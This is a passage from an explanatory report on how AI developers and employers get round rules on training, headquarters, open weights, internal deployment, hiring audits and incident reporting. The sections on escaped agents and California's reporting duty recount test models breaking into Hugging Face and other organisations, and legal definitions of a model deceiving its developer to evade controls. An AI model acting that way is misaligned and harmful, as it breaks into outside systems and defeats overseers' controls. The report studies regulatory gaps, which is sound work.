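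That reading may not last. In December 2025, in *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, the same High Court judge gave Getty permission to appeal, calling the point novel and important. The Court of Appeal was due to hear Getty's case in November 2026, according to *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*, a commentary by the law firm Pinsent Masons.

Getty had more success with its trade mark claim, where the judge found some infringement because Stable Diffusion sometimes produced images bearing Getty's watermark. That claim concerned what users in the UK received, so the place of training made no difference. An American court reasoned similarly in a case that Yew and colleagues describe. Google argued that an Illinois law on biometric data did not apply because the processing took place on remote servers. The court refused to dismiss the case, noting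 that Illinois residents had taken the photographs and uploaded them from an Illinois internet address.

TechnoLlama's *Getty Images v Stability AI*, a commentary on the judgment, attributes the outcome to Britain's strict copyright law. It argues that no AI developer trains in the UK because the country lacks a broad exception for commercial data mining, so British copyright owners have nobody to sue for direct infringement. That result is ironic, but "no developer" is a sweeping claim. Developers also consider chip supply and electricity prices when choosing where to train, so Britain might have little training even under a looser law.

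The EU has tried to prevent the same result. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and its preamble extends this to any model on the EU market, wherever it was trained. A preamble guides courts but doesn't create duties by itself. Yew and colleagues treat it as an open question whether EU copyright law covers training outside the EU. If it doesn't, a developer could write a policy that complies with EU law and still copy freely in another country.

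### Moving the head office to Singapore

Moving a company matters only under rules that depend on where the company is based. The American chip controls are among these rules, and their headquarters test covers a Chinese company's foreign subsidiaries. If the parent itself moves to Singapore and has no parent company of its own in China, it no longer counts as headquartered in China under that test.

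Manus, a company that makes AI agents, began in China and moved its head office to Singapore in 2025. Meta agreed to buy it that December. In January 2026, China's commerce ministry announced that it would review the deal under Chinese rules on exporting technology and investing abroad. Those rules can apply to technology developed in China even if its owner has since left. The move changed how foreign governments and investors might classify Manus, but it didn't exempt the sale from Chinese review.

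Manus may have moved to Singapore for easier access to foreign investors and customers, or because American developers don't offer their best models in China. The move alone doesn't show which reason mattered most, or whether export controls mattered at all. The US government can still blacklist a company with a Singapore address, as it did with Megaspeed.

Singapore has also become less useful for getting chips, because it is one of the five countries that the November 2026 rule singled out. A company that moves there from Beijing still needs a licence, though its application may have a better chance.

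### Keeping a product out of the EU

Meta has withheld some of its Llama models from European companies but not from European customers. In 2024 it announced that it would not release its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU. ITPro's *Meta won't release multimodal AI models in Europe* quotes the company as citing the "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". *Meta restricts multimodal models in the European Union due to privacy concerns* attributes the decision to privacy law, which regulators had said Meta might be breaking by training models on data from Facebook and Instagram. Meta had already withdrawn generative models from Brazil after a similar dispute.

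In this case Meta stated a motive, so it doesn't have to be inferred from the location, but a company in a dispute with regulators has an interest in blaming them. Meta also planned to release the models in the UK, where data-protection law is similar, so the wording of the law can't be the whole explanation. Meta may have feared how EU regulators would apply the law, or hoped that withholding the models would put pressure on them.

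Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, which is part of the licence, withholds the right to use multimodal models from individuals domiciled in the EU and companies with their principal place of business there. This covers both of the Llama 4 models that Meta released, since both are multimodal. End users of products that contain the models are exempt.

Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* explains what this means in practice. An American company can have developers in its Munich office build a product with Llama 4 and then sell it in France. A French company can't build the same product. If it has an American affiliate, the affiliate can build and sell the product, but the French company may not take part. Someone who lives in Spain and works for an American company can use the model at work but not for personal projects.

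So the clause does little to protect European consumers, who can still use Llama 4 through a foreign company's app, with whatever errors and biases the model has. If the regulators were worried that Meta had trained on people's personal data, withholding the finished model doesn't undo the training. The burden falls mainly on European developers, who had no part in the dispute.

The clause may not exempt Meta from the AI Act either. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a developer that clearly excludes the EU market can avoid being treated as the model's provider there. The company that builds the model into a product for the EU then takes on the developer's duties. But Meta expressly lets non-EU companies sell Llama products in the EU, so it would struggle to argue that it has excluded that market.

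Meta also enforced the restriction technically. In the blog post *Multi-modal Llama EU availability*, Durner reported that Hugging Face displayed a notice that Meta had disallowed access to the earlier Llama 3.2 in the EU. A site can block visitors who appear to be in Europe, but neither the site nor Meta controls copies that people elsewhere have already downloaded.

### Do strict rules drive AI firms out?

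AI companies and their allies often predict that regulation will make companies leave. In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act. Within days he wrote that it had no plans to leave. OpenAI signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models in 2025, and it still sells ChatGPT there.

OpenAI gave a similar warning about SB 1047, the California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. It wrote to the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, that the bill would lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. Wiener replied that the bill would apply to companies doing business in California wherever they had their headquarters, so they could not avoid it by moving. After the state passed the lighter SB 53 in 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta kept their head offices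 there.

This record is weaker evidence than it looks. SB 1047 never took effect, so nobody knows what developers would have done under it. Threats to leave can also succeed without anybody moving, if a government weakens or drops a law in response. The companies that stayed in California did so under a rule that the industry had found easier to accept.

Studies of tax avoidance can help, because economists have measured it for decades. Tørsløv, Wier and Zucman (2023), in *The Missing Profits of Nations*, estimated that multinationals shift 36 per cent of their foreign profits to tax havens. They found that foreign companies' subsidiaries in low-tax countries make about ten times as much profit per dollar of wages as local firms do. This gap shows that the companies mostly moved profits on paper, because moving staff there as well would have raised wages along with profits.

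An AI developer is likely to move whatever is easy to move, as the Californian companies did when they shifted production to plants they already owned. If it has chips in another country, it can send a training run there over the internet in an afternoon, and a lawyer can register a holding company in a few days. Persuading several hundred researchers to emigrate is much harder. Stability, for example, trained abroad but remained an English company.

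Customers are harder still to replace. Suppose a developer has a worldwide turnover of €10 billion, earns a fifth of it in the EU and keeps 30 per cent of that as profit. Leaving the EU would cost it €600 million a year. The Commission's maximum fine for a developer of general-purpose models is 3 per cent of turnover, or €300 million in this case. Paying that every year would be cheaper than leaving, and complying would probably be cheaper still. Leaving would be cheaper than paying the maximum fine every year if the EU provided less than 10 per cent of turnover, or if the developer gave its model away and earned nothing in Europe.

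### How a large market binds foreign firms

The EU wrote the AI Act to take advantage of this. The Act applies to any company that puts an AI system or general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. It also covers foreign companies if people in the EU use their systems' output. A business established in the EU comes under the Act when it uses an AI system, even if the servers are in Texas. Such a business seems unlikely to escape the Act by moving its servers abroad, as Yew and colleagues suggest it might, because it would still be established in the EU.

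Foreign developers generally have to appoint a representative in the EU, which gives officials somebody to contact. As Stan reports, the Commission's enforcement powers, which began in August 2026, apply regardless of where a developer has its headquarters, and it can fine a company just for refusing a request for information. The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the EU market, which is a serious threat to OpenAI or Anthropic because they sell to millions of Europeans. It doesn't need an American court's help to do this, because it can act against sales in Europe.

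The reach of the rule about output is less certain. Yew and colleagues imagine a company that runs several AI models outside the EU to label the speech, pictures and sounds in a video. Ordinary software, also outside the EU, then combines the labels into a single tag, and European users search for videos by that tag. The company could argue that Europeans are using the software's output and not the AI's. A court might well reject that argument, because the Act's preamble mentions preventing circumvention as a reason for covering foreign companies, but no court has yet had to decide.

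### Weights that anyone can download

The EU pressures companies mostly through its power to cut off their sales, but a developer that publishes its weights for free may have no European sales to lose. The Commission's guidelines treat offering a model for download in the EU as putting it on the market, so the Act formally applies. Even so, a fine would be hard to collect from a company with no money or staff in Europe. Developers of open models below the systemic-risk tier don't even have to appoint a European representative.

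DeepSeek, a Chinese company, tested this in Italy under privacy law. It told the country's data-protection authority that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it, but in January 2025 the authority ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data. The order concerned DeepSeek's own service, and people in Italy could still download the weights of its R1 model. For the authority's purposes, this displacement was fairly harmless, because people who run the model on their own computers don't have to send data to China. But running the model locally does not reduce the risks that come from its abilities, such as help with a cyberattack.

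Being based in China doesn't exempt DeepSeek from the EU AI Act. Pinsent Masons' *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review* judged in 2025 that the European Commission was very likely to consider designating DeepSeek's model as a systemic risk, whether or not the model passed the compute threshold. Designation would require DeepSeek, among other duties, to protect the model from theft, but that requirement means little for weights it has already released publicly.

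Stable Diffusion shows how little a developer can take back after releasing a model's weights. The first public weights appeared online in August 2022, and by October people had downloaded the open version more than 200,000 times, according to Stability. The High Court of Justice found that downloads of later versions to British computers might run into the millions. Stability blocked the prompts that Getty had used to produce infringing pictures and has since retired all the versions in the dispute, but neither step affects anyone who runs a saved copy offline.

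The judge in Getty's case found that downloading the weights in the UK counted as importing them, but using the model through a website hosted abroad did not, because no copy reached the user. If Getty wins its appeal, copyright owners could therefore act under British law against downloadable weights but not, on this ground, against a foreign company that keeps its model on its own servers. The AI Act, by contrast, works best against such a company, because the company has customers to lose.

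For open weights, officials have to rely on regulating or persuading the companies that host or use the model. They can ask a hosting site to remove it or to block European visitors, as Hugging Face did at Meta's request, but this only slows the spread of a file that other sites already hold. They can also regulate the businesses that use it. From December 2027, a Spanish employer that ranks job applicants with a downloaded Chinese model will come under the AI Act's high-risk rules, just as it would if it used an American company's paid service. But a fraudster can run the same file without dealing with a hosting company, a regulator or the developer.

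## Exemptions for research, internal use, open models and human review

A developer can also stay in Europe, train a very large model and still have few obligations under the EU's AI Act if the model falls outside the Act's definitions or inside one of its exemptions. Even large fines don't matter to a company in that position.

Yew and colleagues sort workarounds into three tiers by how much of the Act still applies afterwards. In the scope tier, a company takes its product outside the Act. For example, it might use AI to label documents in advance and then sell a keyword search of the labels as traditional software. In the exemptions tier, the product counts as AI but the company claims an exemption. Their precedent is Japan, which killed about 330 whales a year under a scientific research exemption in the international whaling rules. In the categories tier, the company accepts that the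 Act applies but aims for lighter duties. For example, it could present tutoring software as a general-purpose model that happens to be useful in schools, to avoid the heavier requirements for high-risk education systems.

Yew and colleagues could document little of this in 2025, but the exemptions have since come under strain because leading developers do risky work with unreleased models.

### Research and development

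Article 2(6) of the Act exempts models and systems that a developer builds and uses "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development done before a product goes on the market or into use.

Legislators wanted to protect innovation and the freedom of science. Without these exemptions, a university team might have to comply with product law before running an experiment. The highest estimate of compliance costs, €400,000 for some systems, would take 40 per cent of a €1 million grant. Safety researchers also sometimes train a model to deceive people to study how to detect deception, and such a model would fail any sensible product standard.

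The research exemption, like the exception for recommender systems in the November 2026 chip rule, depends on what a company uses the technology for. Yew and colleagues point out that Article 2(6) doesn't clearly exclude commercial research from the exemption. A company could therefore label product development as research, or let data from an exempt project "leak" into a product later.

In *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, Pistillo (2025) reads the exemption more narrowly. The word "sole" rules out a model also used for other purposes, and the Act's preamble distinguishes scientific research from "product-oriented" research, which is exempt only until the result goes into use. The Act defines neither term, so Pistillo borrows definitions from EU chemicals law, where scientific research means using less than a tonne of a substance a year under controlled conditions, while product research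 can run at full factory scale. By analogy, training a deceptive model in a sealed environment would be scientific research, but using AI to speed up work on the next commercial model would not. This reading fits the Act's wording well, but chemicals law doesn't bind a court interpreting the AI Act.

### Models that stay inside the company

The Act's duties for general-purpose models start when a developer places the model on the EU market. This trigger comes from product-safety law, where a product usually can't hurt customers until they buy it. It also spares developers paperwork for every experiment. For a small company, fully assessing every version it abandons could cost more than the training.

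But a developer can use an unreleased model internally. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, write that an in-house model may have privileges that a customer's version lacks, such as access to the company's private code and permission to start training runs. Developers also often use "helpful-only" versions in-house, which comply with any request.

Internal models can be well ahead of the ones on sale. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it. Pistillo cites a finding by the evaluator METR that in early 2026 internal models were on average about two months ahead of public ones. Even two months can be a significant lead, since some estimates put Chinese developers no further behind than that.

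It isn't settled whether the Act covers a model that only employees use. The argument that it does relies on the difference between a model and a system, which combines a model with the software, tools and permissions that let it act. The Act covers a system that a developer supplies "for own use in the Union". Under Recital 97, part of the preamble, the developer's own model then counts as being on the market once the developer has built it into such a system. An in-house coding agent is a system, so on this reading the Act would cover most serious internal use. Ansari treats the point as established, but Pistillo calls it an open question.

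There are good arguments on the other side. The article on the Act's scope mentions "putting into service" only for systems, and the definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or prototyping before release. Recital 97 can't override either provision because it is part of the preamble. The recital also exempts a model that a company uses for "purely internal processes", provided these aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A model that helps design its successor is arguably essential to a future product, but its developer could reply that no customer depends on it yet.

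The words "in the Union" may give developers an easier way to avoid the Act. An American developer could give its best model only to staff in San Francisco. Sending the model's research results to colleagues in Dublin might still bring the model under the Act, because of the Act's rule about output. A company that kept both the model and its output in California would have a much better case that the Act doesn't apply, and locking a few European offices out of one model takes little effort.

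If the company later releases that model in the EU, its duties also cover the earlier period. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists both OpenAI and Anthropic as signatories of the EU's code of practice, which requires developers to assess risks "along the entire model lifecycle", including before release. So the gap is widest for a model that never goes on sale. This creates a bad incentive, because a developer that considers a model too dangerous to sell may face fewer duties if it uses the model only internally.

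Even if the Act did cover a purely internal model, officials would learn less about it than about a model on the market. Kwon and Casper point out that developers must submit the detailed report on a model's abilities and test results only when they place it on the market. For a purely internal model, officials mainly get a high-level description of the company's safety procedures, and a report if something goes seriously wrong.

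### Agents that left their test environments

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both incidents happened during testing. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) quotes OpenAI's technical report, which attributes the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face incident to an "internal-only research model", so an unreleased model had harmed an outside company.

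The Commission was already in talks with both developers by 31 July (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). They handed over documents voluntarily, but the Commission's AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests for information (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, citing Euronews). The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said its first requests to developers covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The Commission convened its scientific panel on 9 October to discuss incidents in which developers had lost control of models.

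On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. But *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Some lawyers object that the Act's research exemption covers testing. Article 2(8) supports them if the models were still in development and nobody had put them into use. Their argument is much weaker if employees were already relying on the models for everyday work. The exemption also does not cover testing "in real world conditions", but it is unclear whether a test that was meant to be sealed counts as real-world testing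 if the agent gets out. Timing is another possible defence, because both incidents happened before the Commission's power to fine began on 2 August, although the duties had already applied for a year.

The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists loss of control and cyber offence among the harms that developers of the most advanced models must address. But if the lawyers are right, the Act doesn't apply at the stage where these incidents occurred, so giving the AI Office more staff wouldn't help.

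OpenAI and Anthropic are also relatively easy to investigate, because they sell models in Europe and disclosed the incidents themselves. Kwon and Casper write that, for internal models in general, officials may need to know a model's training compute and uses to show that a rule applies, but can't demand those facts until they have shown that it does. Access can be slow even when the developer is known. The Next Web reports that the EU sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June to share it.

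### What California requires for internal use

California's SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so developers must publish transparency reports only when they release a model. But large developers must also publish a safety framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks from using their models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must review those assessments before using a model "extensively internally" and give the state a confidential summary of internal-use risks every quarter.

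New York's RAISE Act has nearly the same provisions, and also requires large developers to register with the state.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it cover internal use? | Disputed | Yes, for large developers | Yes, for large developers |
| Regular information on internal risks | High-level safety framework | Quarterly summary | Quarterly summary |
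| Unclear words | "In the Union", "purely internal processes" | "Extensively" | "Extensively" |
| Geographical limit | Use or output in the EU | None comparable | Some link to New York |

*Based on Kwon and Casper's and Pistillo's readings of the laws.*

Neither state defines "extensively", which could mean fifty engineers using a model all day or five thousand asking it an occasional question. Unlike a release, extensive internal use may have no clear start date, because a model can pass gradually from experiments to daily work. Its developer may also keep retraining it and giving it new tools, so a summary from March might describe a rather different model from the one in use in May.

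Still, California's approach has a clear advantage over relying on release alone, because officials should hear about the risks of a powerful unreleased model within months, without first having to establish that it is on the market. It also puts little burden on small developers, since these duties apply only to large ones. The EU could similarly require its biggest developers to report on internal use and keep the research exemption for universities.

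### Open models

Article 2(12) exempts AI systems released under "free and open-source licences", unless they are high-risk, do something the Act bans or fall under its disclosure rules for systems such as chatbots. Open-source general-purpose models get only a partial exemption. Developers who publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use can skip some of the technical documentation, but they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. Models with systemic risk don't qualify for this exemption.

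The exemption exists because open models let researchers and small companies build on work they couldn't afford to do themselves. A volunteer group that gives its model away has no sales revenue to pay for a compliance team. Without the exemption, such groups might publish less, while a company like Meta could easily pay for the documentation.

Yew and colleagues warn of "open-washing", in which a company claims the benefits of openness but withholds documentation or attaches a restrictive licence. EuroProspects notes that the Act has no single definition of open-source AI but requires both a free licence and public technical information. Calling a model open is not enough to meet those conditions. Meta excluded EU companies from Llama 4, for example, which is hard to reconcile with the requirement that a licence allow access, use, modification and distribution.

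Excluding systemic-risk models from the exemption limits the damage from open-washing, but this exclusion depends heavily on the compute threshold. An efficient open model below the threshold can keep the exemption until the Commission designates it as a systemic-risk model.

### A human who signs off

The Act's high-risk list covers sensitive uses such as hiring and education. Article 6(3) takes a system out of the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk, including by "not materially influencing the outcome" of a decision. Without this exemption for minor tools, a small company whose software only converts application forms into a standard format could face the same duties as one whose software scores applicants.

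A company might try to use this exemption by having an employee approve the system's recommendations and arguing that the employee makes the decision. Yew and colleagues call such a person a human "veneer" and suggest that a veneer might even take a product outside the Act's definition of an AI system, which requires some autonomy. That seems unlikely to succeed, because the definition lists "recommendations" among a system's outputs. It is more plausible to claim that the system belongs in a less strictly regulated category, but a system on the high-risk list stays high-risk if it profiles people, as software that ranks job applicants normally does.

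The wording of other laws could make this workaround easier. Yew and colleagues report that Workday, which sells recruiting software, has proposed AI policies that would apply only when AI is a "controlling" factor in a consequential decision. If such a policy became law, an employer could argue that the law didn't apply because a manager had the final say, even if the manager rarely disagreed with the software.

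People tend to rely too much on AI advice, so a reviewer may pass on the system's errors and biases. Somebody who handles 480 applications in an eight-hour day has one minute for each, which is hardly enough to read a CV. Removing all credit for human review would still be a mistake, because employers would have less reason to pay for reviewers who do catch errors. An official could test whether a reviewer catches them by adding applications that the software is known to misjudge and counting how many the reviewer corrects.

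## Duties that firms judge and report for themselves

Whether New York City's law on automated hiring tools applies depends on how much say a human has in the decision, as does the EU's exemption from its high-risk rules. The employer judges this for itself and doesn't have to tell anyone if it decides the law doesn't apply. The EU's rules on training data and California's SB 53 also leave much to the judgement of the companies they regulate. When officials rarely check those judgements, outsiders can't tell whether a company that discloses nothing has nothing it must disclose or is hiding something.

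### Who decides that Local Law 144 applies

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, covers software based on machine learning, statistics or AI that employers use to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making" (quoted by DLA Piper). Under the city's rules, software does this if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached by other means.

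Suppose two employers use the same software to score applicants. One gives the score 60 per cent of the weight and the interview 40 per cent, and the other does the reverse. As long as the second employer never lets the score overrule its managers, only the first has to comply with the law. The law firm Fisher Phillips tells employers in a note, *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes*, that the law does not cover them if human managers play the "predominant role".

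A covered employer must pay an independent auditor to compare how the tool treats people of different sexes and races. The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool advances 50 per cent of men and 35 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.7 and keep using the tool.

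The law puts these duties on employers because the city has little power over software companies based elsewhere. The narrow definition also gives employers a reason to rely less on software. But the city keeps no central register of audits, and the law provides no formal way to challenge an employer's decision that it isn't covered.

### What 155 students found

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students look for the required documents as a job seeker would. In October and November 2023, the students spent up to 30 minutes per employer searching its website and its profiles on two job sites. The researchers then removed documents that the students had misidentified and emailed the employers to ask what the search had missed.

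| | Employers | Published an audit | Published a notice to applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

It is tempting to conclude that about 95 per cent of employers were breaking the law, but the study can't show that, because nobody knows how many of them used a covered tool. If only 14 of the 267 employers with open jobs did, every one of them could have published its audit. If a fifth of the 267 did, about 26 per cent complied, and if four-fifths did, fewer than 7 per cent complied. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". They list seven reasons why a job seeker might find nothing, and the employer's legal position differs between them:

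| Why there is nothing to find | Is the employer breaking the law? |
|---|---|
| It uses no automated tool | No |
| It uses one but has decided that the law doesn't cover it | Only if it has decided wrongly |
| It has never heard of the law | Yes, if the tool is covered |
| It is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it is already using a covered tool |
| It has an audit but keeps it private | Yes, if the tool is covered |
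| It sends the notice by email or post | No, as far as the notice is concerned |
| It published the documents somewhere obscure | Possibly, because the audit summary must be conspicuous |

Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another employer published an audit but argued in a long disclaimer that its tool wasn't covered.

The sample came mostly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about shops or warehouses. The students also couldn't see notices that employers send only to applicants, because they didn't submit applications.

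The audits that employers did publish were suspiciously good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below 0.8, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't publish it. One employer had taken down an audit with low ratios for two groups before the students began, though it may have stopped using the tool.

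Keeping a bad audit private can make financial sense, because a published ratio of 0.7 is useful evidence for anyone suing the employer for discrimination. Suppose publishing adds ten percentage points to the chance of a $365,000 settlement, the amount one company paid in 2023 over software that rejected older applicants. Publishing would then cost the employer $36,500 on average. The city's fines go up to $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year for one continuing violation. By the earlier choice formula, hiding the audit for a year is cheaper unless the chance of the maximum fine is above about 7 per cent. In September 2024, more than a year after the law took effect, the city had not brought any enforcement actions, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024).

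The law did change some employers' practices. One told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using automated tools for jobs in New York City but still used them elsewhere, and Columbia News Service found others that were avoiding the tools. It is unknown whether applicants benefited. Nobody has to audit the human reviewers who replace the software, and they may be more biased than it was, in which case the law has moved the discrimination to a method it doesn't cover.

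### Thirty-two companies, reviewed twice

The New York State Comptroller's audit of December 2025 is a better test of the city's enforcement, because the state's auditors and the city agency looked at the same companies. The agency had reviewed the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The state's auditors found at least 17 potential violations, in areas such as the bias auditors' independence and the quality of their data, though several may involve the same company. According to DLA Piper, the agency had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

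How the companies were chosen matters more than the count. DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits, explains that the 32 companies came from lists of published audits compiled at Cornell and by the American Civil Liberties Union. So all of them had already accepted, at least in practice, that they should publish something. Employers that had quietly decided the law didn't apply to them were not on those lists, even if that decision was careless or dishonest.

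The agency relied on complaints to find such employers, but applicants rarely know what software has scored them. Those who did suspect something had trouble reporting it. When the state's auditors made test calls to the city's hotline, 75 per cent of the calls never reached the agency, and one caller was told to complain to the employer.

The agency replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and lacked the resources to do much more than answer complaints. But an agency that looks only at published audits would find little evidence even if most employers were breaking the law. The agency fully accepted 10 of the audit's 13 recommendations, including demonstrations of the tools and better handling of complaints. It declined to look into why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to investigate all the problems the auditors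 had found.

Those refusals came before Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became commissioner around January 2026. The law firm WilmerHale lists algorithmic decision-making among his early priorities and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. It also notes that the commissioner can issue subpoenas, which investigators can use to find out how much weight an employer gives a score. The students had no way to find that out. A bigger budget should therefore help if the agency spends some of it on employers that have published nothing.

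A broader definition would also help. Wright and colleagues propose covering any system that gives applicants a score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result, and requiring employers to file their audits in one place. Without such a register, the number of audits is uncertain. Columbia News Service reported that around 25 companies had filed audits by September 2024, while Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected 116 audits published by early November 2024. Both figures may be right, since one company can publish several audits. The drawback of a broad definition is that even employers who barely look at the scores would have to pay for an audit.

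### Training-data summaries in the EU

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. Outsiders can check compliance with this duty more easily than compliance with Local Law 144, because anyone can see that a model is on the market.

The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, looked for the summaries in August 2026, when the European Commission could begin fining developers. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (AI Accountability Lab, 2026) reports that the lab found 39 and had evaluated 38 of them. The lab judged that another 20 models should have had summaries, not counting older models, which have until August 2027. The researchers graded each summary against the text of the Act and the Commission's explanatory note, using a method they had published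 at an academic conference in June. Most summaries got a C for transparency and between C-minus and D for usefulness.

In its template, the Commission asks developers to name the websites their software has collected text from, but the lab found none that did. Many developers said they had used Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, but didn't say which version. A newspaper therefore can't tell from these summaries whether its articles are in a model's training data. The lab also had to search by hand to find the summaries. OpenAI's was on a general help page, separate from its model documentation.

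The figure of 20 missing summaries is less certain than the 39 found, because it depends on what counts as a separate model. OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. If it made Sol from Luna without major changes, one summary may cover both. Only OpenAI knows whether it did, so a missing summary can be ambiguous, like a missing audit in New York, though much less often.

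The lab found a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax. It found none from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu or Tencent, all of which had recently released models. That fits the problem with freely downloadable weights, whose developers may have little in Europe for the Commission to fine.

The threat of fines seems to have led some developers to publish summaries. The lab noted that many more had done so by the time enforcement began, a year after the duty took effect. But it thinks most of them were complying only in form, and the low grades support that. If inspectors check only whether a summary exists, developers have little reason to do more than publish one.

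Checking whether the summaries are true would take far more work than grading them, because officials would have to compare them with the training data. When the Commission set up its AI Office in 2024, it planned a staff of about 140, some of whom work on research and promoting AI. The office could certainly grade the summaries, since a university lab graded 38 of them. It is much less clear whether the office could examine the data behind dozens of models while also investigating escaped agents and assessing the most dangerous systems.

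### What California makes developers publish

SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to publish a report with each new model. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists the basic contents, which include the release date, the intended uses and a way to contact the developer. Large developers (those with revenue above $500 million a year) must also publish and follow a safety framework. Their reports must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and describe any part outsiders played in those assessments.

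According to a California Assembly analysis, the bill sets no particular standard for managing these risks and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage them. Each developer in effect writes the rule it must obey, and can later rewrite it.

The maximum penalty for a large developer is $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O’Melveny, and only California's Attorney General can seek it. That is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company in this group and 0.01 per cent for one with revenue of $10 billion. The EU's limit is 3 per cent. Several violations could bring the Californian total into the millions, but a developer with $10 billion in revenue would probably worry more about the publicity.

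The first public allegation that a company had violated California's new AI safety law came a few weeks after the law took effect in January 2026. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it rated a "high" cybersecurity risk. Its framework called for extra safeguards to stop such models from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without them. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and it believed that this one couldn't (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

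OpenAI said it was confident it had complied, but accepted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". It also said it had no definitive way to measure that kind of independence, so it relied on indirect tests and its own staff's judgement. OpenAI had written the commitment, interpreted it and carried out the test that decided whether it applied. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Attorney General's office would not say whether it was investigating, and no public ruling on the allegation seems to have followed.

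### A break-in that nobody had to report

Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, a senior official at that office told a legislative hearing that the incident "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain why. Three of the law's four kinds of incident require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth requires a model to have deceived its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena think the break-in arguably met the first two of these conditions, but that the third would have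 been hard to satisfy. The New York and Illinois laws contain the same definition.

A developer may have to investigate for weeks before it knows whether a model deceived it. Arnold and Llerena object that reports are supposed to supply this kind of information, so it makes little sense to require it before a developer has to file one. They would require a report whenever an event was unexpected or revealed a safety failure. Even a mandatory report would have contained little more than the date and a short summary. They describe the existing duties as light-touch, which suggests that a wider definition would not burden developers much. Some limit may still be justified, because an office that received a report of every odd test result might miss the serious ones.

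All public information about the attack came from Hugging Face, which disclosed it first, from OpenAI, and from investigators OpenAI let in from the research groups METR and Redwood Research. A company that volunteers information can also decide which questions to leave out. OpenAI limited the investigators to 18 days of activity, although it had noticed irregularities in May, and they agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked.

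Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, believes the earlier bill would have covered the incident. He has an obvious interest in saying so. But SB 1047 would also have required annual outside audits, and SB 53 does not require them. At the same hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee responsible, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

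### Giving other people something to enforce

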